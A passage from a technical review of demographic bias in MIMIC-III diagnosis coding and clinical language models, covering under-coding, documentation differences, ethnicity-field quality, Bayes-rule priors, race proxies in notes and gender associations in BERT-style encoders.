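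The second of those conclusions is hard to believe. More than 37% of the charts had no operative notes, and procedures made up a third of the unconfirmed codes. Coding guidelines had also changed since the hospital did its billing. Cheng and colleagues note that *Read, Attend, and Code* (Kim and Ganapathi, 2021) found similarly low agreement when two experienced coders re-coded 508 discharge summaries. Those coders took about 30 hours, so they had little time for each summary. Both results are better evidence that coders disagree than that the hospital's codes are wrong.

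Under-coding can also change which patients appear to have a disease. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, a review of hospital charts outside MIMIC, found that only 34% of patients with severe sepsis had a code for it. Of the patients with the code, 42% died in hospital, compared with 28% of all patients whose charts showed severe sepsis. If the sickest patients are the most likely to receive a code, a group that arrives sicker will have a higher recorded rate even if sepsis is equally common in every group. Coding was more accurate for patients in intensive care, so the problem may be smaller in MIMIC-III.

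No published study appears to have measured under-coding in MIMIC-III by ethnicity, gender or age. Searle and colleagues did not break down their results by group, but they released them, so the comparison should not be difficult. They found that more codes were missing when the diagnosis list was longer (a correlation of 0.50). Older patients have more codes per summary, so coders may miss more of their diagnoses. However, the correlation does not show that coders miss a larger share of diagnoses on longer lists, since a longer list gives them more chances to miss something.

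The closest evidence in MIMIC-III concerns deaths after discharge. In *EHR Safari*, Boag, Oladipo and Szolovits (2022) found that 15.5% of White patients and 15.2% of Black patients had a recorded death within a year, but that among patients with a recorded death, Black patients had died sooner. They concluded that more deaths of Black patients were missing after a legal change reduced the data available from social security records. This is plausible, but their survival curve includes only people who died, so it shows when deaths happened, not how many there were.

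### How notes differ between groups

Coders work from the notes, so a group whose notes mention fewer problems will probably have fewer codes. *Analysis of Race, Sex, and Language Proficiency Disparities in Documented Medical Decisions* (Amiri, Vakil and colleagues, 2024) tested for such differences in the notes, using 451 MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Two experts marked every passage that contained a medical decision, such as defining a problem or choosing a drug, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 56,759 passages in ten categories. The researchers then compared patient groups within types of disease and corrected for multiple tests.

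The counts differed most clearly by language. Among patients with circulatory disease, the count for defining a problem was 1,812 for those proficient in English and 1,036 for those who were not. For one group of metabolic and immune disorders, the counts were 1,550 and 1,100. These counts are presumably adjusted for group size, because almost six times as many patients were proficient in English. Clinicians may learn less from patients they cannot easily talk to, but the study did not control for education or income, and it had at most 67 patients who were not proficient in English.

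Amiri and colleagues found no significant differences by race or sex. The result for race is weak evidence of equal documentation because only about 100 patients were not White, and they were spread over several groups.

A much larger study looked at the words themselves. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, ran a word-counting program on 1.85 million MIMIC-III notes by doctors, nurses and other staff, and adjusted for the patient, the hospital stay, the diagnosis and the writer. Most of the differences were statistically significant, and all were tiny:

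| Share of words in a note | Men | Women | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 1.39% | 1.41% | 1.42% | 1.39% | 1.36% |
| Parts of the body | 1.90% | 1.86% | 1.87% | 1.79% | 1.97% |
| Reasoning and uncertainty | 4.63% | 4.67% | 4.63% | 4.76% | 4.75% |

The average note has 271 words, so the gender gap in negative emotion is about one extra word every 18 notes. Gender and ethnicity together explained less than 0.06% of the variation in each measure for which Markowitz gives the figure. Impersonal pronoun use mostly did not differ by ethnicity, and 48 of the 50 most common content words were the same for men and women.

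Markowitz interprets the differences as bias, but the program's categories fit medical notes badly. It counts "pain" as an emotion and "lead" as a sign of reasoning, even where "lead" means an ECG electrode. The word "pain" appeared in 22.7% of notes on White patients, 19.8% of those on Black patients and 14.7% of those on Asian patients, but these raw percentages don't account for the groups' different illnesses.

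Other researchers have searched for language that stigmatises patients or casts doubt on what they say. *Echoes of Biases* (2023) found stigmatising language in 21.5% of MIMIC-III notes and reported that it was 1.86% more likely for Black patients than for White patients. In *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024) used MIMIC-III to choose 13 terms that express doubt, then counted them in 54,936 admission notes from three other hospitals. The adjusted odds of finding at least one were 1.21 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 1.22 times as high in intensive care. Overall, 71% of notes contained such a term. If that were the rate for White patients, an odds ratio of 1.21 would put the rate for Black patients at about 75%. Most of the matches were "denies" and "reports", which are routine in medical notes, while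 "claims" appeared in only 0.3% of notes.

*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* used a narrower definition on 13.7 million notes from outside MIMIC. Fewer than 1% of the notes contained language that undermined the patient's credibility. The adjusted odds of such language were 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and did not differ between Hispanic and White patients.

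A clinician who doubts a patient's account may take longer to make a diagnosis, but none of these studies tested whether the language led to missed diagnoses or missing codes. The wording could still affect a model directly, because *Write It Like You See It* (2022) reports that race is detectable even in redacted notes.

### Quality of the ethnicity field

All comparisons by ethnicity in MIMIC-III also depend on a field that staff filled in for administrative purposes. According to MIMIC's *The admissions table*, the field comes from the hospital's system for admissions, discharges and transfers, and its value sometimes changes between admissions of the same patient. At the hospitals that Lee and colleagues studied, the value came from the patient or a registrar's judgement, and the same may be true at MIMIC's hospital in Boston.

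The field combines race and ethnicity, so a patient who is both Black and Hispanic may appear under only one of them. It also has many possible values, and *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026) found 36 in a sample of about 3,350 patients. Some values name a region as well as a race, such as "Asian – Vietnamese", and researchers usually merge these into broader groups. Others give no usable answer. *See Me, Believe Me* lists "unable to obtain" and "patient declined to answer" among the values it removed, along with "other" and "multi-race ethnicity".

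The usual alternative, a combined "Other" group, mixes patients known to belong to a small racial group with patients whose race is unknown. Boag and colleagues separated the two and found that 9.4% of the patients labeled "Other" had a recorded death within a year of discharge, compared with 14.7% of those whose race was not specified. A diagnosis rate for the combined group is therefore an average of two quite different populations.

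How often MIMIC-III records a patient's race incorrectly is unknown. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared the race recorded in three American children's health systems with what 4,333 parents reported. Even with the most lenient matching, the two agreed for only 79% to 88% of children. Errors can also be more common in some groups. *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity* found 42,617 patients in a national COVID-19 database whose race was put in the wrong category when hospitals' records were combined. Black patients made up 15% of the database but 46% of those misclassified.

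Random errors in demographic labels make groups' diagnosis rates look more alike than they are. Suppose a diagnosis has a rate of 30% in one group and 20% in another, and one in eight of the patients recorded in each group belongs to the other. The recorded rates would be 28.75% and 21.25%, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to 7.5. Researchers can check recorded race and ethnicity against patients' notes. PhysioNet distributes 17,281 sentences from the notes of 12,000 MIMIC-III patients, annotated for race and ethnicity.

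### Which differences a model should learn

A model can properly learn a difference in prevalence, because the disease is more common in one group. It can also properly learn a difference caused by selection, as long as hospitals use it for patients who reach intensive care in the same way as the patients in its training data. Missed diagnoses and missing codes are both label errors if the model is meant to detect disease. If it is meant only to reproduce correct billing, a missed diagnosis is not an error, because the coder was right to omit a disease that no clinician had diagnosed.

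In the example above, the right prediction for group B depends on why its recorded rate is lower. If the disease is less common in the group, the model should predict it less often. But if clinicians miss more of the group's cases, a model that learns the lower rate will tend to miss the same patients. Jeong and colleagues used UK Biobank data to train models to identify people with undiagnosed disease. The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer of these people than the models trained on the blood results.

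Testing a model against recorded diagnoses may not reveal the problem. Jeong and colleagues compared anaemia models using one method, and the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying which patients had anaemia-range blood results at the time.

MIMIC-III contains some of the evidence needed to separate the four explanations. Researchers could compare haemoglobin or creatinine results with the codes for anaemia or kidney disease in each group to estimate how many cases clinicians or coders missed. Rereading the notes would show how many of those the coders missed. Neither method can separate prevalence from selection, because the database has no information on people who never reached the hospital's intensive care units.

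## How group frequencies become learned associations

Suppose two patients have the same symptoms and test results, but one belongs to a group in which a diagnosis code is twice as common. A model that fits its training data well will usually give that patient a higher probability of having the code. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. It happens whether the disease is more common in that group or the other group is under-coded.

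### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

The odds of a diagnosis are the probability that a patient has it divided by the probability that they do not, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. For a patient in group $g$ whose record contains evidence $x$, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the code as

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x,g)}{P(y=0\mid x,g)} = \log\frac{r_g}{1-r_g} + \log\frac{P(x\mid y=1,g)}{P(x\mid y=0,g)}$$

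Here $y$ is 1 if the admission has the code and $r_g$ is the group's recorded rate. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, the best prediction from the patient's group alone. The second is the log of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the evidence is among the group's admissions with the code than among those without it.

Suppose a diagnosis is recorded for 10% of patients in group A and 5% in group B, and a patient's symptoms have a likelihood ratio of 6 in both groups. In group A, the odds rise from 1/9 to 6/9, a probability of 40%. In group B, they rise from 1/19 to 6/19, or 24%. On the log-odds scale, the symptoms add 1.79 in both groups, but the starting point is −2.20 in group A and −2.94 in group B.

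If a hospital flags every patient with a probability of at least 30%, it will flag only the patient from group A. Reaching that threshold takes a likelihood ratio of 3.9 in group A and 8.1 in group B.

The effect of the group depends on the strength of the evidence:

| Likelihood ratio | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| 6 | 40.0% | 24.0% | 16.0 |
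| 13 | 59.1% | 40.6% | 18.5 |
| 100 | 91.7% | 84.0% | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 98.1% | 1.0 |

The gap is widest when the evidence is ambiguous and almost disappears when it is overwhelming. Differences in recorded rates should therefore affect a model that codes discharge summaries less than one that works from admission notes.

### Why training approximates Bayes' rule

Developers do not program Bayes' rule into a diagnosis model. The model approximates it because of the cross-entropy loss. Take 100 training admissions from group B with the same evidence, 24 of which have the code. If the model gives all of them the probability $q$, their average loss is

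$$-0.24\log q - 0.76\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero. This happens when $0.24/q = 0.76/(1-q)$, so $q = 0.24$. The average loss there is 0.551, compared with 0.608 at a prediction of 0.40 and 0.633 at 0.10. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) explains that cross-entropy is one of a family of "proper" losses, for which the true probability always gives the lowest expected loss. Here the "true" probability is how often the code is recorded, even if the disease is more or less common than that.

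In the network of Mullenbach and colleagues, the input to the function $\sigma$ is the predicted log-odds. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that training can equally be described as minimising a loss on this number. The classifier can therefore add up the terms of Bayes' rule. If one entry of the note's vector were 1 for patients in group B and 0 for those in group A, its best weight would be −0.75, the difference between the two groups' prior log-odds.

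*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) applies the same reasoning to rare categories. It states that when a model fits its training data perfectly, its output for each category is proportional to the category's frequency in the training labels multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence given that category. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) adds that a model of limited capacity may not learn these probabilities accurately, so the prior behind its predictions can differ from the label frequencies. The rates recorded in MIMIC-III are therefore only a guide to a trained model's priors.

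How close a real model comes to the ideal depends on the model and the data. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which even the best possible logistic regression is badly calibrated: its predicted probabilities do not match the actual frequencies. They expect large modern networks to be better calibrated, because a simple adjustment to a miscalibrated network's outputs would lower its loss, and training has probably already made such adjustments.

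This argument is weaker for small datasets, where a model can fit the training examples closely and still give poor probabilities for new patients. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. MIMIC-III 50 has only 8,066 training summaries, so Bayes' rule predicts the direction of a model's group differences better than their exact size.

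### Calibration and missed cases

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that ordinary training tends to produce a model that is calibrated within each group. Developers do not have to aim for this or give the model the patient's group, as long as the model's average loss is close to the lowest possible for a model that is given the group. In experiments on income data and on criminal defendants in Florida, the trained models were fairly close to calibrated for the groups examined.

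Even a model that is calibrated for each group can miss a larger share of true cases in the group with the lower rate. In the example, patients from group B need stronger evidence to reach the 30% threshold. If the evidence is distributed in the same way among true cases in both groups, a calibrated model will find a smaller share of the true cases in group B. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that when groups have different rates and the outcome is not perfectly predictable, a model with a low enough loss must give different average scores to patients with the same outcome in different groups. A recall gap can therefore appear even if every training label is correct.

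### Models that ignore the patient's group

Now suppose the model has no information about group, and 90% of the training patients come from group A. The overall recorded rate is 9.5%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises this to about 39% for a patient from either group. The hospital now flags both patients. If the recorded rates are correct, flagging the patient from group B is a mistake, because that patient's true probability is 24%.

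But suppose that group B's true rate is also 10%, and that coders left out half of its cases at random. If the likelihood ratio of 6 applies to the disease itself, both patients have a true probability of 40%. Only half of the sick patients in group B have the code, so a model that uses group learns a probability of 20% for the patient in group B. This is lower than the original 24% because the uncoded patients have the same symptoms but count as negative examples, which reduces the symptoms' likelihood ratio for the code from 6 to 4.75 in group B. The blind model gives both patients a probability of 38%.

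| Situation | Prediction | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rates are correct | True probability | 40% | 24% |
| | Model that uses group | 40% | 24% |
| | Blind model | 39% | 39% |
| Half of group B's cases lack a code | True probability | 40% | 40% |
| | Model that uses group | 40% | 20% |
| | Blind model | 38% | 38% |

So the model that ignores group is wrong when the recorded rates are correct, and the model that uses group is wrong when group B's cases are under-coded. The second error is serious because the model's prediction for a patient in group B reaches 30% only when the true probability is 60%.

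As with the UK Biobank anaemia models, the model that fits the recorded codes better would be worse at detecting the disease. A researcher might notice that the same symptoms predict the code less well in group B, but this could also happen because the symptoms are less informative in that group or because staff record them less reliably.

### Shared patterns and the largest group

The training loss is an average over patients, so each group counts in proportion to its size:

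$$L = \sum_g w_g L_g$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of the training examples and $L_g$ is its average loss. In MIMIC-III 50, the shares are 0.701 for White patients and 0.026 for Asian patients. Suppose that a change to the model's weights would lower the average loss for White patients by 0.01 and raise it for Asian patients by 0.20. The total would fall by 0.007 and rise by 0.005, so the change would improve the overall loss even though the harm to each Asian patient is 20 times the benefit to each White patient.

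Such trade-offs arise when a model has to use one pattern for both groups, either because it is too simple to learn two or because the input does not show which group a patient belongs to. A large network that can tell the groups apart may be able to fit both if it has enough examples of each.

A model that learns one association for all groups can mispredict their risk. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. A recorded family history of the disease multiplied the odds by 1.80 for White participants but by only 1.02 for Black participants, probably in part because the family histories of Black participants were less complete. A model without race used 1.26 for everyone, and it predicted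 too little risk for Black participants and too much for White participants.

Adding race to the model raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model's ability to rank Black participants by risk barely changed (AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.611). The model without race had underpredicted Black participants' risk even though they made up 69% of the cohort. Their risk was higher than that of White participants with no recorded family history, and that model had to use one baseline for both.

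This is a real case of a race-blind model making the kind of error shown in the first half of the table above. Zink and colleagues tried several definitions of the cancer outcome and found the same pattern. They warn that adding race may not help when the label is biased, as in the second half of the table.

### Estimates from small groups

A group can also have too few cases for a model to learn accurately how often a diagnosis is recorded in that group or what evidence typically accompanies it. Shim and colleagues' data included 5,651 summaries for White patients and 208 for Asian patients. A code with a true recorded rate of 5% in both groups would have about 283 positive examples among the White patients' summaries and about 10 among the Asian patients'. If a useful phrase appeared in 30% of those positive examples, it would appear in about 85 summaries for White patients and three for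 Asian patients.

By chance, the rate in the Asian sample of 208 could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%, while the rate in the White sample would probably be between 4.4% and 5.6%. The Asian sample has about a 5% chance of containing five cases or fewer, which would be at most half the true rate. A model that fitted such a sample closely would learn a difference as large as the one between groups A and B, even though the true rates are equal.

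Training can also miss real differences between groups. Developers often penalise large weights or stop training early so that the model does not memorise chance patterns. With these safeguards, ten positive examples from Asian patients may be too few for the model to learn how they differ from other patients, in which case it will apply the other patients' patterns to them.

Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on each group's calibration error. The limit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{w_g}$, where $w_g$ is the group's share of the data, so it is higher for smaller groups. At the group shares in MIMIC-III 50, it is about five times as high for Asian patients as for White patients. The actual error may still be no larger for Asian patients, because the limit describes only the worst case.

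In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide a group's prediction error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible use of the available information. Bias, in this technical sense, comes from using a type of model that suits the group poorly. Variance comes from the chance contents of the training set, and a small sample mainly increases this part of the error. More records from the same source reduce variance but leave noise unchanged. Reducing noise requires other kinds of information about each patient.

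Chen and colleagues used the notes of 25,879 adults in MIMIC-III to predict deaths in hospital. The error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, who were only 3.4% of the sample, even though White patients were 70.8%. It was highest for the "Other" group. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different error rates. A group's size and how often it has the outcome are therefore not enough to predict how accurate a model will be for that group.

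Error fell for every group as the training set grew, and some gaps between groups narrowed. In preliminary tests, fitting a separate model for each group made predictions worse because each model had fewer examples to learn from. A small group can therefore benefit from sharing a model with a large one, even though the large group influences the model more.

Chance also affects training. Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, fine-tuned models on MIMIC-III with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. Models with similar overall accuracy differed substantially in their accuracy for particular groups. A gap between groups in a single training run may therefore be due to chance, which is harder to rule out when a group has few patients.

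Increasing a group's share of the training data does not reliably solve these problems. Tan, Shen and Chen (*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, 2026) used MIMIC-IV and eICU, a database of intensive-care stays at many American hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one source, then added as many as 1,000 more from another hospital or, in MIMIC-IV, another type of admission. They found no significant relationship between the change in an ethnic group's share of the data and the change in the model's accuracy for that group.

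Accuracy fell as the gap widened between how often the model predicted the outcome in a group and how often it occurred. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If 10% of a group's patients have an outcome and the model predicts it for only 4%, at least 6% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Even so, the result fits the Bayes' rule account, in which added data can harm a group by moving the model's prior away from the group's actual rate.

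### Proxies for race in clinical notes

Notes can still indicate a patient's ethnicity after it is removed from a model's input. They contain proxies, which are words or other features that reveal a patient's group without naming it. A model can use a proxy in the same way as a recorded ethnicity, though usually with less certainty.

*Write It Like You See It* measured how much nursing notes reveal about race. The researchers removed explicit terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from 668,768 notes on 28,032 Black and White patients in MIMIC-III, then trained several models to predict each patient's self-reported race. The best model combined two methods that used only word counts and reached an AUROC of 0.83. The best result at a second hospital, in New York, was 0.78, so the finding is not limited to Boston.

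Some of the most predictive words for Black patients were names of conditions more common among them, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. The strongest was "mongolian", probably from "Mongolian spot", an old name for a birthmark common in newborns with darker skin. Newborns were a fifth of the MIMIC-III patients in the study, but they do not explain the overall result, because the AUROC was at least 0.80 in each adult unit the researchers tested.

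Words about skin, such as "reddened", "pale" and "bruising", were associated with White patients. The researchers see no clinical reason for bruising to be less common in Black patients, and suggest that nurses may be missing it on darker skin. If so, gaps in care help models identify race.

Other proxies were social, such as the word "husband", which appeared in the notes of 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. Seeing the word multiplies the odds that a married woman is White by only 1.28, but ten independent clues of the same strength would multiply them by about 12. This helps to explain why the AUROC fell only to 0.73 when the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race.

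The researchers also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of patients from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and in about three quarters of cases they said their answer was a complete guess. They guessed correctly for 70% of the White patients and 37% of the Black patients, mostly because they tended to guess "White".

The survey suggests that a physician who reviews a model's output would struggle to notice when a note's wording reveals the patient's race. It does not show that the model was better than the physicians, because the researchers deliberately chose four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two for which its prediction was uncertain. The model itself would therefore have scored about 50%.

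Discharge summaries also contain proxies for race. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied Black and White patients in MIMIC-III and found that only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. They ran the summaries through two versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model and used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into individual features. A single feature distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.72 in the larger version and 0.63 in the smaller one. It responded to explicit mentions of Black identity and to words about cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

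### From proxies to predictions

When the input gives only partial information about a patient's group, the ideal prediction is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to it:

$$P(y=1\mid x) = \sum_g P(g\mid x)\,P(y=1\mid x,g)$$

In the original example, the prediction is 40% for a patient who certainly belongs to group A and 24% for one who certainly belongs to group B. If the wording of a note makes group B 80% likely, and has no other bearing on the diagnosis, the prediction is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 24%, or about 27%. This is below the 30% threshold, so the hospital would not flag the patient, even though the model received no group label.

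*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) used this formula to predict what happens when doctors under-diagnose one group. If a model can identify the group from the image, it will learn to miss that group's cases. Otherwise, it will learn one pattern for everyone, and the missing labels will slightly lower its predictions for all groups. Comparing the groups would then not reveal the problem, because the model's errors would be about the same size for each.

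To test this, they took medical images, including chest X-rays, and relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. They then compared models trained on these labels with models trained on the original ones. When a separate model identified the group with an AUROC below 0.9, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. When the group was easier to identify, accuracy tended to fall more for the mislabelled group and mostly stayed steady for the other.

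Jones and colleagues then froze each disease model and trained a new final layer to predict the patient's group. Among models trained on the false labels, those for which group was easier to predict from the images also retained more information about it. This relationship was not significant among models trained on the original labels. Biased labels can therefore lead a model to retain information about group that it would otherwise be less likely to keep.

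### A simulation with synthetic treatment labels

*Write It Like You See It* also tested whether proxies in MIMIC-III notes could carry a bias from training labels into a model's recommendations. The researchers took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly gave half of these patients an imaginary condition that made them eligible for an imaginary treatment. They generated treatment decisions that favoured White patients. With a disparity of 10 percentage points, for example, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received the treatment.

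A logistic regression learned to predict these decisions from the condition and the redacted nursing notes. Over 100 simulations, a disparity of 10 points in the training labels led to a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a disparity of 30 points to a gap of nearly 10. The model therefore reproduced about a third of the bias, though it had no direct information about race.

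The weighted average above can explain a reduction of this size. A model that identified race perfectly would predict treatment for 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients. Suppose instead that the probability of being White, inferred from the notes, averages two thirds for White patients and one third for Black patients. The average predictions would then be 76.7% and 73.3%, a gap of 3.3 points instead of 10.

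The simulation is good evidence that proxies in these notes can transmit a bias, but poor evidence of how much real diagnosis models reduce one. Half of the simulated patients were Black, compared with about a tenth of the patients in the source data. The treatment also depended only on race, chance and the imaginary condition, so the notes contained no clinical evidence about it. Real notes usually contain strong evidence about the diagnosis, which leaves less room for race to affect the prediction.

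A smaller gap in predicted probabilities can also produce a larger gap in decisions. Suppose a hospital treated only the eligible patients whose predicted probability was above 75%, the average for both groups together. Each patient's treatment would then depend on whether their notes made them seem more likely to be White or Black. If that impression was correct for three quarters of each group, the hospital would treat 75% of the White patients and 25% of the Black patients, a gap of 50 points compared with 10 in the training labels.

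## Demographic associations present before diagnosis fine-tuning

A diagnosis model can link demographic groups with diseases before fine-tuning on ICD-9 codes, because some groups appear alongside particular illnesses and behaviour more often than others in its pretraining text. Continued pretraining on MIMIC-III notes gives the encoder a second source of associations.

### The log-probability bias score

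Many encoders, including BERT, are masked language models, which learn to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Researchers can test such a model by giving it a sentence with a blank and reading the probability it assigns to each word that could fill the blank.

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, turned this into a measure of bias. One of their test sentences is "____ is a programmer". The probability of "he" in the blank means little by itself, because a model may favour "he" in any sentence of this form. They therefore hide "programmer" as well and measure the probability of "he" again. The score for a word $w$ compares the two:

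$$s(w) = \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{topic shown})}{P(w \mid \text{topic hidden})}$$

The log-probability bias score is the score for the male word minus the score for the female word. Suppose that showing "programmer" raises the probability of "he" from 20% to 30% and lowers the probability of "she" from 10% to 5%. The scores are log 1.5 = 0.41 and log 0.5 = −0.69, so the bias score is 1.10 towards men. This equals log 3, because the odds of "he" over "she" have tripled from 2:1 to 6:1. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) still uses the same correction for baseline probabilities, because a model can give one gender a higher probability even when the sentence has no topic.

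The correction should cancel out a general preference for male words, but it may not do so completely. When Kurita and colleagues tested BERT on lists of personality traits, 80.0% of the positive traits and 78.9% of the negative ones were associated more with men. The split would probably be more even if hiding a trait gave a fair average over all the traits that could fill the gap.

Kurita and colleagues also found that a pretrained model can introduce a gender difference into a task whose labels are nearly balanced. They trained a small classifier on BERT's vectors to decide which of two people, if either, a pronoun refers to. "Neither" was the right answer for 10.3% of the male pronouns in the training data and 9.8% of the female ones. The classifier gave "neither" an average probability of 11.5% for male pronouns and 13.9% for female ones. They attribute the difference to BERT, since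 the labels would have produced a small gap in the other direction.

### Further pretraining on MIMIC-III notes

Zhang and colleagues used the score to measure what training on MIMIC-III notes adds. They started with SciBERT, a BERT model pretrained on scientific papers, and continued its pretraining on MIMIC-III notes without any diagnosis labels. They later used the resulting encoder for 57 prediction tasks. They compared this encoder with the original SciBERT on eight medical topics, using sentences adapted from real notes, such as "this is a 50 yo ____ with a hx of heroin addiction", where "hx" means history. They varied these sentences to produce between 256 and 18,000 per topic.

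In SciBERT, the scores for men and women differed significantly for two of the eight topics, heart disease and mental illness. After further pretraining, they did so for every topic except analgesics (painkillers). In this table, a positive gap means the model associates the topic more with men. The last column shows the expected gap if the model simply reproduced the share of men among patients whose discharge notes mention the topic, given that about 56% of all patients are men.

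| Topic | Gap in SciBERT | Gap after MIMIC-III notes | Men among patients with the topic | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | −0.19 | +1.86 | 64.6% | +0.36 |
| Heart disease | −0.13 | +0.62 | 58.7% | +0.11 |
| Addiction | −0.11 | +0.54 | 57.4% | +0.05 |
| Analgesics | −0.83 | −0.18 | 56.9% | +0.03 |
| Diabetes | −0.15 | +1.07 | 56.3% | +0.01 |
| Hypertension | −0.02 | +0.84 | 55.8% | −0.01 |
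| "Do not resuscitate" orders | +0.04 | +0.72 | 51.9% | −0.17 |
| Mental illness | −0.25 | +0.35 | 48.4% | −0.31 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the notes moved the model towards the majority gender for each topic. Mental illness does not fit this pattern, because women were 51.6% of the patients with that topic, but the model went from leaning towards women to leaning towards men. Hypertension is also hard to explain this way, because its share of men is the same as the overall share, which the score should already have corrected for.

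All eight topics moved towards men, by at least 0.6. A topic's share of men may have influenced how far it moved, since HIV has the highest share and moved the most (2.05). The correlation between the share of men and the size of the shift is about 0.75, but it falls to about 0.3 without HIV. The general shift probably has a common cause, such as the phrasing of the test sentences. BERT similarly leans towards men for both good and bad traits.

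The counts of two and seven significant topics are less informative than they look. SciBERT's gap of 0.83 for analgesics was not significant with 480 sentences, while its gap of 0.13 for heart disease was significant with 18,000. Many of these sentences differ only in details such as the patient's age or an abbreviation, so treating each as separate evidence makes small gaps look more certain than they are.

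The direction of the gaps is better evidence that pretraining on MIMIC-III notes changed SciBERT's gender associations. The model leaned towards women on seven topics before this pretraining and towards men on seven after it. However, the changes do not match the gender ratios in the notes.

### Distances between word vectors

Sogancioglu and colleagues looked for gender associations in the vectors that represent medical terms. They compared ClinicalBERT and BioWordVec, two published models trained partly on MIMIC-III notes. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT, so its vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence, while BioWordVec is an older type of model with one fixed vector per word. For each model, they used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a direction that represents gender, then calculated the cosine similarity between that direction and each term's vector.

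They averaged the absolute values of these similarities over 221 mental disorders, 15 sexually transmitted diseases and 639 personality traits. The averages were between 0.03 and 0.04 for ClinicalBERT and between 0.04 and 0.08 for BioWordVec. Since they treat zero as the absence of bias, they conclude that both models are biased and that BioWordVec is more biased than ClinicalBERT.

However, an average of absolute values would be above zero even if the terms had nothing to do with gender. For random vectors with $d$ entries, it would be about

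$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

Random vectors would give 0.029 at ClinicalBERT's length of 768 entries and 0.056 at BioWordVec's length of 200. Real word vectors are not random, so these figures are only a guide, but the reported averages are close to them. The difference between the two models' averages may simply reflect the length of their vectors.

Some individual terms stand out more, such as depression, which scored 0.11 towards men in ClinicalBERT even though women are more likely to be diagnosed with it. Antisocial personality disorder leaned towards women in both models, although it is more common in men. A score of 0.11 would be unusual for a single random vector of this length, but less unusual for one picked out from more than 200 disorders. The paper is also inconsistent about depression, which is closer to men in its table but closer to women in its discussion.

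Zhang and colleagues' model associated mental illness as a whole more with men, while four of the five disorders in Sogancioglu and colleagues' table were associated more with women. These results therefore leave open the question about mental illness that Zhang and colleagues' experiment raised.

### The 2026 audit of ClinicalBERT

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tested whether the model's associations for race and gender together follow the wording of MIMIC-III notes, as they should if the notes are their source. Soetan concluded that the model itself creates most of the bias.

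The audit used 98 sentences from MIMIC-III, each with one blank for the patient's race and gender and another for a word about behaviour, as in "The ____ patient became ____ when attempts were made to reposition them". Soetan filled the first blank with each of eight descriptions, such as "black female", and compared the model's predictions for the second blank with its predictions for a White man. Zhang and colleagues had done the reverse, having the model predict the patient's gender.

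ClinicalBERT gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities for Black patients of both genders. "Agitated" was less likely for Black patients than for White men but more likely for Hispanic and Asian men. Soetan then counted how often such words appear in notes on patients of each recorded race. "Refused", for example, had a rate of 15.38 in notes on Black patients and 7.75 in notes on White patients, but ClinicalBERT gave it a lower probability for Black women.

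Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%) went in the opposite direction to the word counts, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. Soetan calls this bias amplification and infers that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

The main figure, a 21 to 11 split, is weak evidence for that, because a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time if agreement and contradiction were equally likely. Also, not all 32 findings are significant. The audit counts 17 significant findings elsewhere, and its detailed comparison includes words such as "cooperative" and "compliance" that are not among them.

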